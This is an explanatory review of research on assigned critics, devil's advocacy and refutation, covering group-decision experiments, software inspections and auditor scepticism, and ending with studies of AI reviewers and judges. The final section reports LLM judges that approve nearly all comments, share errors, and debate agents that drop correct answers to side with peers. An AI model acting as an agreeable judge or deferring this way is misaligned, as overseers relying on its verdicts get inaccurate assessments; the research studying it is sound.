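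These groups were preparing to defend their decision, as people do before a murder board. A company very sure of its benchmark result could face hostile questions without having read its critics. Kerschreiter and colleagues ended the experiment once the groups had chosen their articles, so they measured which articles people wanted to read but not whether reading them changed anyone's mind.

### What remains of groupthink

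Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, gave the best-known account of why groups agree on bad decisions. In a 1972 book he argued that close-knit groups can value harmony so much that members censor their own doubts, pressure dissenters and mistake silence for consent. He called this groupthink. His main example was the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers approved although some of them had misgivings.

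The evidence for groupthink theory as a whole is weak. A 1990 review by Park found only 16 empirical studies and concluded that they partly supported the theory. None showed a significant overall effect of cohesiveness, which Janis had considered the most important cause. Two of his other causes, members who think alike and isolation from outside opinion, have more support. Groupthink is also hard to test because researchers cannot easily create a close-knit group under severe stress in a laboratory.

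The historical support for Janis's theory has weakened too. Roderick Kramer re-examined two of the cases in 1998 using newer evidence and argued that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had consulted more outside experts than Janis thought. Kramer also argued that both presidents relied more on their own reading of the situation than on any consensus among their advisers.

The experiments on hidden profiles and one-sided reading support the narrower claim that people who happen to agree discuss too little and read too selectively, even if they are strangers who met an hour ago. These problems don't require a close-knit group, so Janis's remedies can be worth trying even if his theory is wrong. He advised leaders to withhold their opinions at first, assign the same problem to several independent groups, and have a different member play devil's advocate at each meeting.

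### Devil's advocates and opposed plans

Management researchers often compare devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which someone also builds a rival plan on contrary assumptions and the group hears the case for both. If a company wants to build a factory because it expects sales to grow, a devil's advocate attacks the sales forecast. In dialectical inquiry, someone also assumes that sales will fall and argues for renting space instead. The countercase in safety engineering works much like dialectical inquiry.

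In 1990, Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of earlier experiments on both techniques. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite it, along with a later review, as evidence that such techniques improve group decisions. They also point out that dissent may not be the reason. Both techniques make a group work through its decision in an orderly way, and an equally orderly procedure without a critic might have helped just as much.

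Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is the better technique. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since Richard Mason introduced dialectical inquiry in 1969. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. Most of the experiments used students, and most of the field studies used practising managers working under a leader, so the two kinds of study differ in much more than method. A field study of one company also cannot show how well the same managers would have planned without the technique.

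Experiments on assigned critics have had mixed results. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994), 25 groups worked on a complicated planning task. The groups that used devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those that used dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans. When members scored low on cognitive complexity (how many aspects of a problem a person takes into account), the devil's advocacy groups made worse recommendations than all the others, and their members participated less equally.

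In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), final-year students and experienced managers ran companies in a business game. Dialectical inquiry left the companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or ordinary consensus. The players also liked it best, though it had been less popular in earlier experiments.

The results of the planning experiments are hard to score because an open-ended plan has no correct answer. Somebody has to grade each plan, and a group that has just heard a long list of criticisms may learn to write one that merely sounds more careful. A business game produces a result that does not depend on a grader's judgment, although the game's designer decides which strategies succeed.

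### The same arguments from a believer

Nemeth doubted that devil's advocates could provide the benefits of dissent without the ill feeling, as they are meant to, and in the late 1990s she began a series of experiments with colleagues at Berkeley. She describes the experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal-injury case by computer. They had to agree on an award for the victim's pain and suffering, using a scale that rose in steps of $75,000. All participants favoured less than $150,000. They saw messages that the experimenters had written in advance, not each other's. In one version everybody agreed. In the others, a person labelled B argued for a large award, either because B believed in it or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.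 B's words were identical in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter thought about both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of their original opinion.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then asked whether a better devil's advocate could replace an authentic dissenter. Participants discussed a management problem for eight rounds with a dissenter who again followed a script. This dissenter was either authentic or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned arguments, and one known to agree with them. Each participant then wrote down as many solutions as possible.

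People who had faced the authentic dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced any of the devil's advocates. This was true even when the devil's advocate believed the arguments and everyone knew it. That person used the same words as the authentic dissenter, and the only difference was that the experimenter had asked for the criticism. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because there is no point in trying to change the mind of someone who is acting.

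The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ significantly. A devil's advocate's real opinion may still make a difference, since an experiment can easily miss a small effect.

Nemeth and colleagues gave every critic the same script, which let them isolate how an audience reacts to a critic. But a scripted critic can't look for new evidence the way a refuter would, so this design could not detect whether being told to attack a claim makes someone search harder. And if a refuter finds leaked answers in a benchmark, the leak is real whether or not the refuter believed in the objection beforehand.

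Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raise two further doubts about this kind of research. Reading a dissenting opinion on your own may affect you differently from arguing with a dissenter in a group that has to reach a decision, and a more creative solution is not necessarily a better one.

Nemeth makes an exception for role-play that takes real work. She told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm where people who have decided to buy a stock must spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. She considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without an actual dissenter. The main difference from the devil's advocate in her experiments is that the memo's writer has to investigate. Nobody has shown that the memos improve the firm's returns, but the effort may make up for some of the missing conviction.

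### Real disagreement and assigned critics together

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy in groups whose members talked to each other. The participants were 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, enough for 67 groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately chosen the same option, and in others one member differed from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. All groups could then ask for more information before making a final decision.

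Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search for information. This seems to be largely because people who learn that a colleague disagrees become less confident and so more willing to read opposing views. This fits the finding that highly confident groups ignored opposing articles even when they expected a debate. A devil's advocate may not reduce the group's confidence, because everyone knows the advocate was assigned to object.

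The experiment is more realistic than Nemeth's because its participants were working adults who met face to face. But like hers, it used a task with no right answer. Searching both sides equally may waste time when nearly all the good evidence is on one side.

People often keep putting money into a losing choice, or increase the amount. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied this tendency in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*. They had people divide money between two alternatives, first alone and then in groups of three over several rounds. The tendency fell in groups that had started with different preferences and also used a devil's advocate.

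Role-play may therefore have some value when it is added to an existing disagreement, possibly because the person in the minority then has permission to keep objecting after the group's first decision. However, an investment that has lost money so far can still be the better one, so persisting with it is not always a mistake. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether it was rational to cut back.

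### Reading alone and meeting

Software engineers have run experiments on inspections that come closer to refutation. In an inspection, several people look for faults in a document or program, usually by reading it separately and then going through it together in a meeting. Adam Porter of the University of Maryland tested whether the meeting is worth having, since it delays the work until everyone is free.

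Porter compared ordinary inspections with inspections in which the reviewers skipped the meeting and read the material separately a second time. He ran the experiment with 21 graduate students in 1995 and again with 27 professional developers in 1996. Reviewers found more faults without meetings. All of the advantage came from the second stage, where they found more new faults by reading separately again than by meeting. Porter also saw no convincing evidence that meetings were better for finding any particular faults.

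Meetings had one clear benefit, which was removing false positives (reported faults that turn out not to be faults). Porter concluded that meetings may be worthwhile for this reason, or because people need to make decisions and coordinate their work, but not as a way to find faults. This fits the theoretical case for letting refuters search separately and then having a panel check their objections.

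Philip Johnson had independently run a similar experiment with different people and a different task. In *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, Porter and Johnson (1997) re-analysed the data from both experiments in a common framework and found that the main results matched, although some details differed. Two experiments that agree despite using different people and tasks are more convincing than one experiment with twice as many people. Porter and other colleagues also studied about 3,000 inspections in industry and found that those without meetings did as well as those with them. That study is larger and more realistic, but the teams that didn't hold meetings may have differed in other ways from those that did.

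All the reviewers in these inspections were looking for faults, with or without a meeting, so the comparison tests only the effect of contact between them. It shows that people who are all trying to refute something can do so at least as well apart as together, but not that refuters find more faults than graders.

### What the researchers counted

The word "better" means something different in almost every one of these experiments.

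| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Was there a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nemeth and colleagues | Number and quality of solutions | No |
| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey | How one-sidedly groups searched for information | No |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Persistence with a losing investment | No |
| Stone and colleagues | Quality of assumptions and recommendations | No |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Choice of the best candidate | Yes |
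| Porter's inspections | Faults found | Yes |

Originality is useful to someone designing a product, but a reviewer of a company's accounts needs to find out whether the accounts are right. A balanced search for evidence is closer to what the reviewer needs, since people who never read opposing evidence will miss the faults it reveals. However, people who do read it may still dismiss it.

Choosing the best pilot is closer still to a real review, because the group's choice is either right or wrong. But most of the groups in which the facts were divided among members began with a wrong opinion, so anything that unsettled them could only help. In a real review the majority is often right, and a critic can talk people out of a true belief as well as a false one. To measure both effects, researchers would have to give groups a mixture of true and false claims, then count the true claims they rejected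 and the false claims they accepted. None of the experiments with devil's advocates described here did that.

Only the software inspection experiments counted faults directly, and they used no devil's advocates, so none of these experiments directly measured how assigned critics affect the number of faults found.

### Critics inside the group

Almost all the critics in these experiments were members of the group they criticised, or pretended to be. They had the same papers as everyone else, or a few extra facts, and could not run their own tests. They also had to win over the people they disagreed with. An outside refuter can bring new evidence and report it to someone who took no part in the original decision.

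In the pilot experiment, each group's decision had to be unanimous, so a member who preferred the best candidate could have blocked any other choice. In 16 of the 42 groups with such a member, that person still agreed to hire someone else. A formal veto, such as the audit reviewer's power to withhold approval, is of little use if the person holding it can be talked out of an objection.

Outsiders have trouble getting people to listen. After the Catholic Church dropped the role of devil's advocate in 1983, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens to argue against making Mother Teresa a saint. Hitchens was an outsider and an authentic dissenter who had already called her a fraud. According to Spirituality & Health, the Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism led officials to examine the evidence more carefully, but she cannot compare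 the case with one in which the Church hadn't invited him.

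## Experiments with practising auditors

Auditors check other people's claims for a living, so experiments with them resemble real reviews more closely than experiments with students do. Researchers often recruit auditors at their firms' training sessions, give them a file on an invented company, and vary one detail between groups.

### The same claim in two wordings

Fukukawa and Mock (2010), in *Does Assertion Framing Affect Professional Skepticism?*, varied whether auditors judged a claim or its opposite, which is close to the difference between grading a claim and trying to refute it. The participants were 61 senior auditors at a US Big Four firm, with four years' experience on average. They all received the same case about a toolmaker that had gone public a year earlier and whose internal controls were not strong.

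The auditors assessed a company's accounts receivable, the money that customers owed it. Thirty-one judged statements that the accounts were right, such as "The balance of the accounts receivable is fairly presented." The other 30 judged the same statements with "not" added. Three statements covered whether the debts existed, whether the company had valued them properly and whether its sales records were accurate. A fourth covered the balance as a whole.

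For each statement, the auditors divided 100% between the accounts being right, the accounts being wrong, and uncertainty that they could not assign to either. Suppose an auditor puts 50% on right and 10% on wrong, and leaves 40% unassigned because she has seen too little evidence. Her belief that the accounts are wrong is 10%. The plausibility that they are wrong is 50%, because it also includes the unassigned 40%, which further evidence might move to wrong. With an ordinary probability, she would have to split the 40% between right and wrong, which would hide how little she knew.

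Treating risk as a plausibility also makes sense of an old habit in audit planning. Fukukawa and Mock explain in *Auditors’ Evidence Evaluation and Aggregation Using Beliefs and Probabilities* that auditors could set some risks at the maximum, 100%, when that seemed efficient. A plausibility of 100% means only that the auditors have no evidence yet that the accounts are right, whereas a probability of 100% would mean they were certain of an error.

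Both groups gave their answers before and after seeing the results of the audit tests. These are the averages for the three specific statements.

| Wording and stage | Belief that the accounts are right | Belief that they are wrong | Unassigned | Plausibility that they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right", before the evidence | 29.9% | 11.5% | 58.6% | 70.1% |
| "Wrong", before the evidence | 11.8% | 27.6% | 60.6% | 88.2% |
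| "Right", after the evidence | 51.5% | 16.2% | 32.3% | 48.5% |
| "Wrong", after the evidence | 34.0% | 33.1% | 32.9% | 66.0% |

The negative wording significantly raised both the belief and the plausibility that the accounts were wrong (p ≤ 0.003 at both stages). It did not significantly change the unassigned part.

Fukukawa and Mock interpret this as greater scepticism, but the auditors, with little information, may have leaned towards whichever statement they were given. Before the evidence arrived, the first group favoured "right" by 30% to 11%, and the second favoured "wrong" by 28% to 12%. If so, a negative wording would replace one bias with another without making auditors more careful.

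The evidence consisted of customers' replies about what they owed, the credit department's answers about bad debts, and checks on a sample of sales. This evidence roughly halved the unassigned part in both groups, but the groups still differed by about 17 percentage points in plausibility. When Fukukawa and Mock analysed the three statements separately and allowed for each auditor's first answer, only the difference on whether the debts existed was statistically significant. The other two differences were in the same direction, and a study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect on a single statement.

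The auditors' judgements of the whole balance were also inconsistent with their judgements of its parts. The balance is fairly presented only if the debts exist, the values are proper and the sales records are accurate, so it should be at least as likely to be wrong as any of these. Yet after seeing the evidence, the group with positive statements gave a plausibility of 60.5% to an error in valuation and only 48.5% to an error in the balance as a whole. The second figure is also the average for the three parts, so the auditors may have let two reassuring answers partly offset a worrying one. A refuter who did this would discount a good objection to one part because the others seemed sound. Fukukawa and Mock also found, among 48 auditors from Japanese firms, that overall judgements did not follow the rule that every part must hold.

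In *Auditors' Risk Assessments*, Mock and Fukukawa (2016) repeated an earlier experiment of theirs with American practitioners. The earlier paper, *Audit Risk Assessments Using Belief versus Probability*, had tested wording alongside the choice between beliefs and probabilities. Negative statements again led to significantly higher assessed risk, but some results did not replicate, particularly for assessments made after the audit evidence. The effect on first impressions is therefore better established than the effect on final judgements. Mock and Fukukawa conducted all these experiments, and their American samples may overlap, so a replication by other researchers would add more.

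Auditors who assess risk as higher do not necessarily find more errors. Fukukawa and Mock did not mark answers as right or wrong, and they gave both groups the same evidence, so neither group had to look for it. An auditor who said that every account was probably wrong would score very high for scepticism on their measures but would also reject many accurate accounts.

### How the starting hypothesis affects the search

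In a real audit, the auditor also decides what evidence to collect. In 1993, McMillan and White studied how an auditor's initial hypothesis affects how they search for evidence and revise their beliefs.

In the master's thesis *The effect of hypothesis framing, prior expectation and professional trait scepticism*, Das (2016) examined how people search for evidence in a going-concern task, where they judge whether a company can stay in business. Das framed the question as one of either failure or viability, and gave participants financial ratios that looked either weak or strong. American auditors, from juniors to partners, tended to select evidence that could disconfirm the hypothesis, while accounting students at an Australian university tended to look for confirmation.

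Das thinks the auditors were more sensitive than the students to the consequences of missing a company that is about to fail. This is plausible, since an auditor who gives a clean report on such a company may be sued and lose their reputation. But the auditors and students also differed in age and country, so the comparison cannot show that auditing experience caused the difference.

High stakes seem to have a similar effect outside the laboratory. When a company may have to correct accounts it has already published, its audit firm sends a team to re-examine the firm's own opinion. According to Notre Dame Business' *To Restate or Not Restate*, the accounting researcher Ricchiute found that these teams looked for evidence against the opinion, especially when the stakes were very high, although earlier research had suggested they would look for evidence to support it. So insiders can act as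 refuters when their firm has more to lose from a hidden error than from an admitted one. However, these teams start work after someone has already raised a serious doubt, and an ordinary reviewer does not have that help.

Colleagues can also influence how sceptical an auditor is. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors’ professional skepticism* reports an experiment in which some professional auditors learned that the risk of fraud had seemed low at the planning stage. They were less sceptical during the later work than auditors who had no fraud assessment. A moderate or high assessment made auditors more sceptical overall, but seniors responded only to a low assessment, which made them less sceptical. A firm that wants a refuter to examine an account might therefore withhold the planning team's assessment until the refuter has finished.

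People also bend new information to fit the option they already favour, often without noticing. *Predecisional distortion of information by auditors and salespersons* reports this tendency in both groups, though it was significantly weaker in auditors. Making participants answerable for their decisions, much as a supervisor's review does, reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople but not at all among auditors. Auditors may already act as if someone will always check their work. If so, the prospect of an engagement quality review will do little to make an audit team read its evidence more fairly, and the reviewer will have to find the distortion afterwards.

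### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

Regulators require auditors to be sceptical, but researchers disagree about what that means. *Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Quadackers, Groot and Wright, 2014) describes two views. Under the neutral view, an auditor neither believes nor disbelieves the company's managers. Under the presumptive doubt view, an auditor assumes some dishonesty unless the evidence indicates otherwise.

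The two can reach different decisions from the same evidence. Suppose a neutral auditor, going by past cases, starts with a 10% chance that a sales figure is wrong, and a doubting auditor starts with 30%. A test clears 90% of correct figures but also 30% of wrong ones. If the test clears this figure, the neutral auditor's estimate falls to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 3.6%,

and by the same calculation the doubting auditor's falls to 12.5%. If their firm accepts risks below 5%, the neutral auditor can stop. The doubting auditor needs to run a second, independent test, and a second clear result brings her estimate down to 4.5%. She spends more of the client's money, and she has a 70% chance of catching a wrong figure that slipped past the first test.

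A refuter searches with presumptive doubt, which means acting as though the claim may well be false, whatever he privately thinks. He needs to be neutral when he weighs what he has found, or he will mistake a weak objection for a refutation.

The choice of view affects how to read the experiments. Fukukawa and Mock adopted presumptive doubt, so an auditor who assessed a higher risk from the same evidence was more sceptical by definition. On the neutral view, the same auditor might instead be biased against the client. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, note that researchers also differ in whether they treat scepticism as a personality trait or look at how much risk an auditor assesses or how much evidence she demands.

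Firms have little evidence to guide them in selecting refuters with a personality test. Das measured scepticism with a well-known questionnaire, which he cut from 30 items to 16 because the full version fitted his data poorly. In his first analysis, sceptical students chose evidence differently from less sceptical ones, but the effect among auditors was marginal. When he accounted for how the question was framed and for prior expectations, he found an effect among auditors but none among students.

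### Scepticism that finds nothing

A refuter who searches carefully for errors in a true claim will usually find none. How an employer treats that result affects how willing people are to search next time.

In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) asked 89 audit seniors from two large firms to rate an imaginary junior named Sam. Sam noticed that revenue in a sporting-goods division had risen by 7% while its workforce and floor space had each shrunk by about 20%. Sam had good reason to investigate and did so, going well over the time budget. Some seniors read that the division had moved work overseas and that its revenue was correct. Others read that the overseas operation had recorded revenue too early.

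Sam had the same evidence and made the same decisions in both versions. On a scale from −5 to +5, where 0 meant "met expectations", Sam's average rating was 3.26 when he found an error and 1.65 when there was none to find. Psychologists call this an outcome effect, because the raters judged a decision by how it turned out. The difference is nearly one standard deviation. The ratings were similar in a 2016 experiment with 96 seniors at another firm (3.18 and 1.69).

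Even the Sam who found nothing was rated above "met expectations", so the lower rating that Brazel and colleagues call a penalty was a smaller reward. The difference could still matter when juniors compete for promotion, since luck decided which of them got the higher rating.

The researchers hoped a written explanation would help, so for about half of the seniors they added a note to the budget file describing the mismatch, the auditing standards that called for extra work, and the tests Sam had done. The note made almost no difference to the average rating when Sam found nothing, which was 1.63 without it and 1.67 with it. Seniors who read the note were somewhat more inclined to see the extra hours as a normal cost of the audit, but that result was borderline and did not carry over into their ratings. About a fifth of the participants later misremembered whether they had seen an explanation,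 but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Two other remedies had already failed in 2016: having the junior consult the supervisor more, and giving the audit team stronger backing from the client's audit committee.

Whether these ratings would discourage a junior from investigating depends on what happens to one who ignores the mismatch. If one investigation in ten finds an error, a junior who always investigates would average about 1.8. A junior who ignores the mismatch and stays within budget would do better with a rating of 2, but worse if the supervisor notices and gives a 0. Brazel and colleagues did not include a junior who ignores the mismatch, and suggest this as a subject for later work.

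A firm could avoid the outcome effect by having supervisors rate the decision to investigate before they learn the result. The same precaution would suit anyone who employs refuters. An AI company that pays refuters a bonus for each fault they find in its benchmark reports will reward those who happen to receive bad reports.

### How clients react to challenge

Auditors get much of their evidence from the people they are checking, who can be more or less helpful. The American Accounting Association's *You Catch More Flies with Honey* summarises an experiment with 219 working people who had dealt with external auditors. Each played an operations manager in a dispute over whether the company should write down the value of old inventory.

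Participants who met with more scepticism than they expected felt more negative towards the auditor, which made them less cooperative. The extra scepticism brought in better evidence only if the auditor also dealt with these negative feelings. Neither apologising nor explaining that the standards required the questions reliably helped, but a short compliment did. With a very sceptical auditor, 51% of participants shared evidence that contradicted their own position if the auditor had complimented them, compared with 23% if not.

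*Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will* (Eutsler, Holderness and colleagues, 2019) reports two similar experiments. In the first, with 137 people, a very sceptical auditor caused ill will, which led participants to hand over less evidence and to recommend more strongly that the company change its auditor. The second, with 183 people, varied how well the evidence supported the client's accounts. Scepticism caused less ill will among participants who knew their evidence was weak. Clients with sound accounts may therefore resent a challenge most, and an auditor who treats resentment as a sign of guilt could suspect the wrong clients.

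Nobody in these experiments had a job or a bonus at stake. A real manager with something to hide might give no more information to a friendly auditor than to a rude one. The experiments still show why a refuter should have direct access to records where possible, because a refuter who depends on the claimant's goodwill has to limit how many questions they ask.

Pressure from clients also affects auditors. In a survey reported by the DeGroote School of Business, 90% of auditors had experienced bad behaviour from clients, and a third said that clients had bullied them. The researchers then ran an experiment on whether such rudeness affects auditors' judgement and scepticism, and concluded that rude clients get weaker audits. Politeness can also weaken an audit. Freeman Magazine describes an experiment in which some auditors knew that the client would fill in a satisfaction survey at the end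 of the audit. These auditors were more aware that the client was trying to persuade them, but were reluctant to press for better evidence, so training them to spot persuasion would not have been enough.

### Brainstorming about fraud

Since the early 2000s, American auditing standards have required audit teams to discuss how a client might commit fraud. The rule is based on the assumption that auditors will think of more possible frauds together than apart, which Tina Carpenter tested in an experiment published in 2007. Auditors first listed possible frauds on their own and then met in teams that mixed ranks, as real audit teams do.

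The teams ended up with fewer ideas than their members had produced separately, but more good ones, including some that came up only in discussion. Their assessments of fraud risk also rose, particularly when the case contained a fraud. This difference suggests that the discussion helped them tell a fraudulent company from an honest one. A negative wording that raises suspicion of every account does not help with this.

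This is good evidence for collaborative review, but it differs from the results of the software inspection experiments, in which reviewers found more new faults by rereading separately than by meeting. The difference may be due to the tasks. A software reviewer has the whole document and can find a fault alone, while an auditor imagining how a fraud might happen may need one colleague's knowledge of the warehouse and another's of the sales bonuses. But Carpenter's auditors also had a second chance to think about the case when they met, so some of their new ideas might have occurred to them in a second session alone. The inspection experiments controlled for that.

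James Hunton and Anna Gold published a later field experiment in 2010, but the journal retracted the paper in 2012, so its results should not count as evidence for either side. They had reported that auditors who worked separately and pooled their ideas did better than teams in open discussion.

In a survey of auditors described in the Journal of Accountancy's *Risk assessment response processes for auditors*, the partner in charge led the brainstorming meeting about 40% of the time, and those teams identified slightly fewer risks. Watts, one of the researchers, suggests that partners may know better which risks are real, or that staff may hold back in front of them. Partners also tended to lead the meetings for larger clients, which could account for some of the difference. Of the auditors surveyed, 41% said they had changed their approach in response to the risks they identified.

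Staff may speak more freely where colleagues treat questions as a way to learn. In *Rank, Firm Culture, and Professional Skepticism* (2019), 166 auditors of different ranks worked through a typical audit task. Those in firms with a supportive learning culture searched for information more sceptically and were readier to act on their doubts. Higher rank was not consistently associated with a more sceptical search. The researchers could not assign people to firms at random, and sceptical auditors may seek out supportive employers. The result is still evidence against the idea that friendly colleagues are necessarily lenient reviewers.

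## Controlled tests of AI reviewers

Researchers can give an AI reviewer the same file hundreds of times and change only one sentence of its instructions. They cannot do this with an auditor, who would remember the first reading. Such tests could show whether telling a reviewer to refute a claim makes it find more faults. Most published tests also change something else, such as the model or the number of reviewers, so they cannot isolate the effect of that instruction. They do explain fairly well why AI reviewers agree with each other.

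### Shared wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

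Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so students would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than random picking predicts. But the differences between pairs suggest that this doesn't fully explain the models' agreement. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture matched more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since two good models that both give the right answer will then seem to share an error. Even so, a company that uses a competitor's best available model as its second reviewer may get less independence than it expects.

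Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was often especially large for models from its own company. It underrated models that were more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

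Because AI judges share errors, a panel of them is also equivalent to a smaller number of independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that majority voting is therefore not a general remedy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared groups of two to five judges on rating sentiment and rating toxicity. At every group size, groups whose judges differed in both model and other design settings had less bias than groups whose judges differed only in model.

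### Judges that accept almost everything

AI judges also tend to approve what they read. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, call this agreeableness bias. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and these labels served as the right answers.

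Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 comments, it would catch about 40 of the 75 invalid ones and wrongly reject about 150 of the 925 valid ones.

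A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. That is poor, but independent judges would do worse. If 14 independent judges each caught a quarter of the invalid comments, at least half of them would object to the same invalid comment only about 4% of the time. The real judges did better because their verdicts overlap, with some faults obvious to most of them and others to almost none. The vote also counts missing verdicts against a comment, which may account for some of the difference.

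Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, under which a comment fails if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. This raised the share of invalid comments rejected to 30.9%, while the group still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Of 1,000 comments, the veto would reject about 23 invalid ones and 42 valid ones, so somebody would still need to check the objections. The researchers chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so a team without labels would have to guess it.

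A rule that required ten votes for "valid" did slightly worse than the veto, although the two rules sound almost the same. About one verdict in ten was missing or unreadable. The ten-vote rule counted these as objections and the veto ignored them, so the handling of missing verdicts affected the result even though both rules used the same verdicts.

Jain and colleagues wanted to know what share of each model's feedback was valid, and for that purpose they could correct the bias instead of outvoting it. If a share *g* of the comments is valid, and a judge accepts a share *a* of valid comments and rejects a share *b* of invalid ones, it will approve

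*g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *b*)

of all the comments. With *a* = 0.96 and *b* = 0.25, a model whose feedback is 90% valid gets 93.9% approval. The researchers used the human labels for some models to estimate *a* and *b*, then worked backwards to *g* for the others. Their largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto and 17.6 for the worst single judge. The method assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model. It also corrects only the total, so it cannot tell a student which comments to ignore.

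The judges in this experiment were graders who classified each comment as valid or invalid. An instruction to look for faults might have made them stricter and also led them to reject more valid comments.

### Debates that lower accuracy

In multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. It is a form of collaborative review despite the name, because no agent has to defend a side and all of them can change their answers.

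Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared a majority vote on AI agents' first answers with a majority vote after two rounds of debate. They formed ten groups of three agents from three small models released in 2024 or earlier, and gave them questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics.

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons. Accuracy fell for all ten groups on the common-sense questions and for seven on general knowledge, but rose for six of the ten on mathematics. One group fell from 40% to 28% on general knowledge, while a group with one agent of each model rose from 58% to 63%. Nine of the 30 changes were smaller than two percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

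When agents changed their answers, they moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent with a right answer was most likely to abandon it when none of the others agreed, much like the participants in Asch's line experiment. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. This did not reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases it increased them.

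The main theoretical advantage of discussion is that it pools facts, but every agent saw the same question, so they had no separate facts to share. The instructions also asked each agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer, which may have encouraged agents to defer to the others. Debate may have worked better in mathematics because an agent can check each step of another's solution. The experiment is good evidence against unstructured discussion among small models and weaker evidence about stronger models that hold different information.

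### Adversarial Review

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, designed a procedure for checking code in which one agent challenges another agent's review. A main agent writes the code, and a reviewer lists its faults. A critic then checks whether each reported fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer and critic exchange messages until they agree, for at most five rounds, and no agent edits the code in the meantime. The main agent then revises the code, and the process repeats until the reviewer and critic agree straight away that the code has no faults.

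Qiu and Gill first tested the procedure on 105 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Every agent used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved (of 57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code once | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Review and revise one's own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
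| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

MARS uses three separate reviewers and a fourth agent that weighs their reasoning and decides. The figures for MARS come from Qiu and Gill's results table. Their text gives 85% and 43 hard problems, but the gains it reports over simpler methods, five percentage points and three hard problems, fit the table. Adversarial Review leads MARS by about five problems, or roughly one standard error, so chance could explain the difference.

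### How F1 works

The next test scored the reviews themselves, using a measure called F1 that combines two others. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are correct. Recall is the share of the known faults that the reviewer found. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a program has 10 known faults, and a reviewer makes eight reports, four of which are correct. Precision is 4/8, recall is 4/10, and F1 is 0.44. If the reviewer then adds one more correct report and seven false alarms, recall rises to 5/10 but precision falls to 5/16, and F1 drops to 0.38. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is a judgement about which mistakes matter. A reviewer with a lower F1 may still be better for a dangerous system, where a missed fault can do more harm than several false alarms.

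### The critic that gave way

The test used SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real changes that programmers proposed to existing software. GPT-5.2 judged each AI reviewer's comments by comparing them with those of the human who originally reviewed the change, so a valid comment that the human had not made could count as a mistake.

Adversarial Review came last. Its F1 was 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer, 0.501 for MARS and 0.503 for two separate reviewers.

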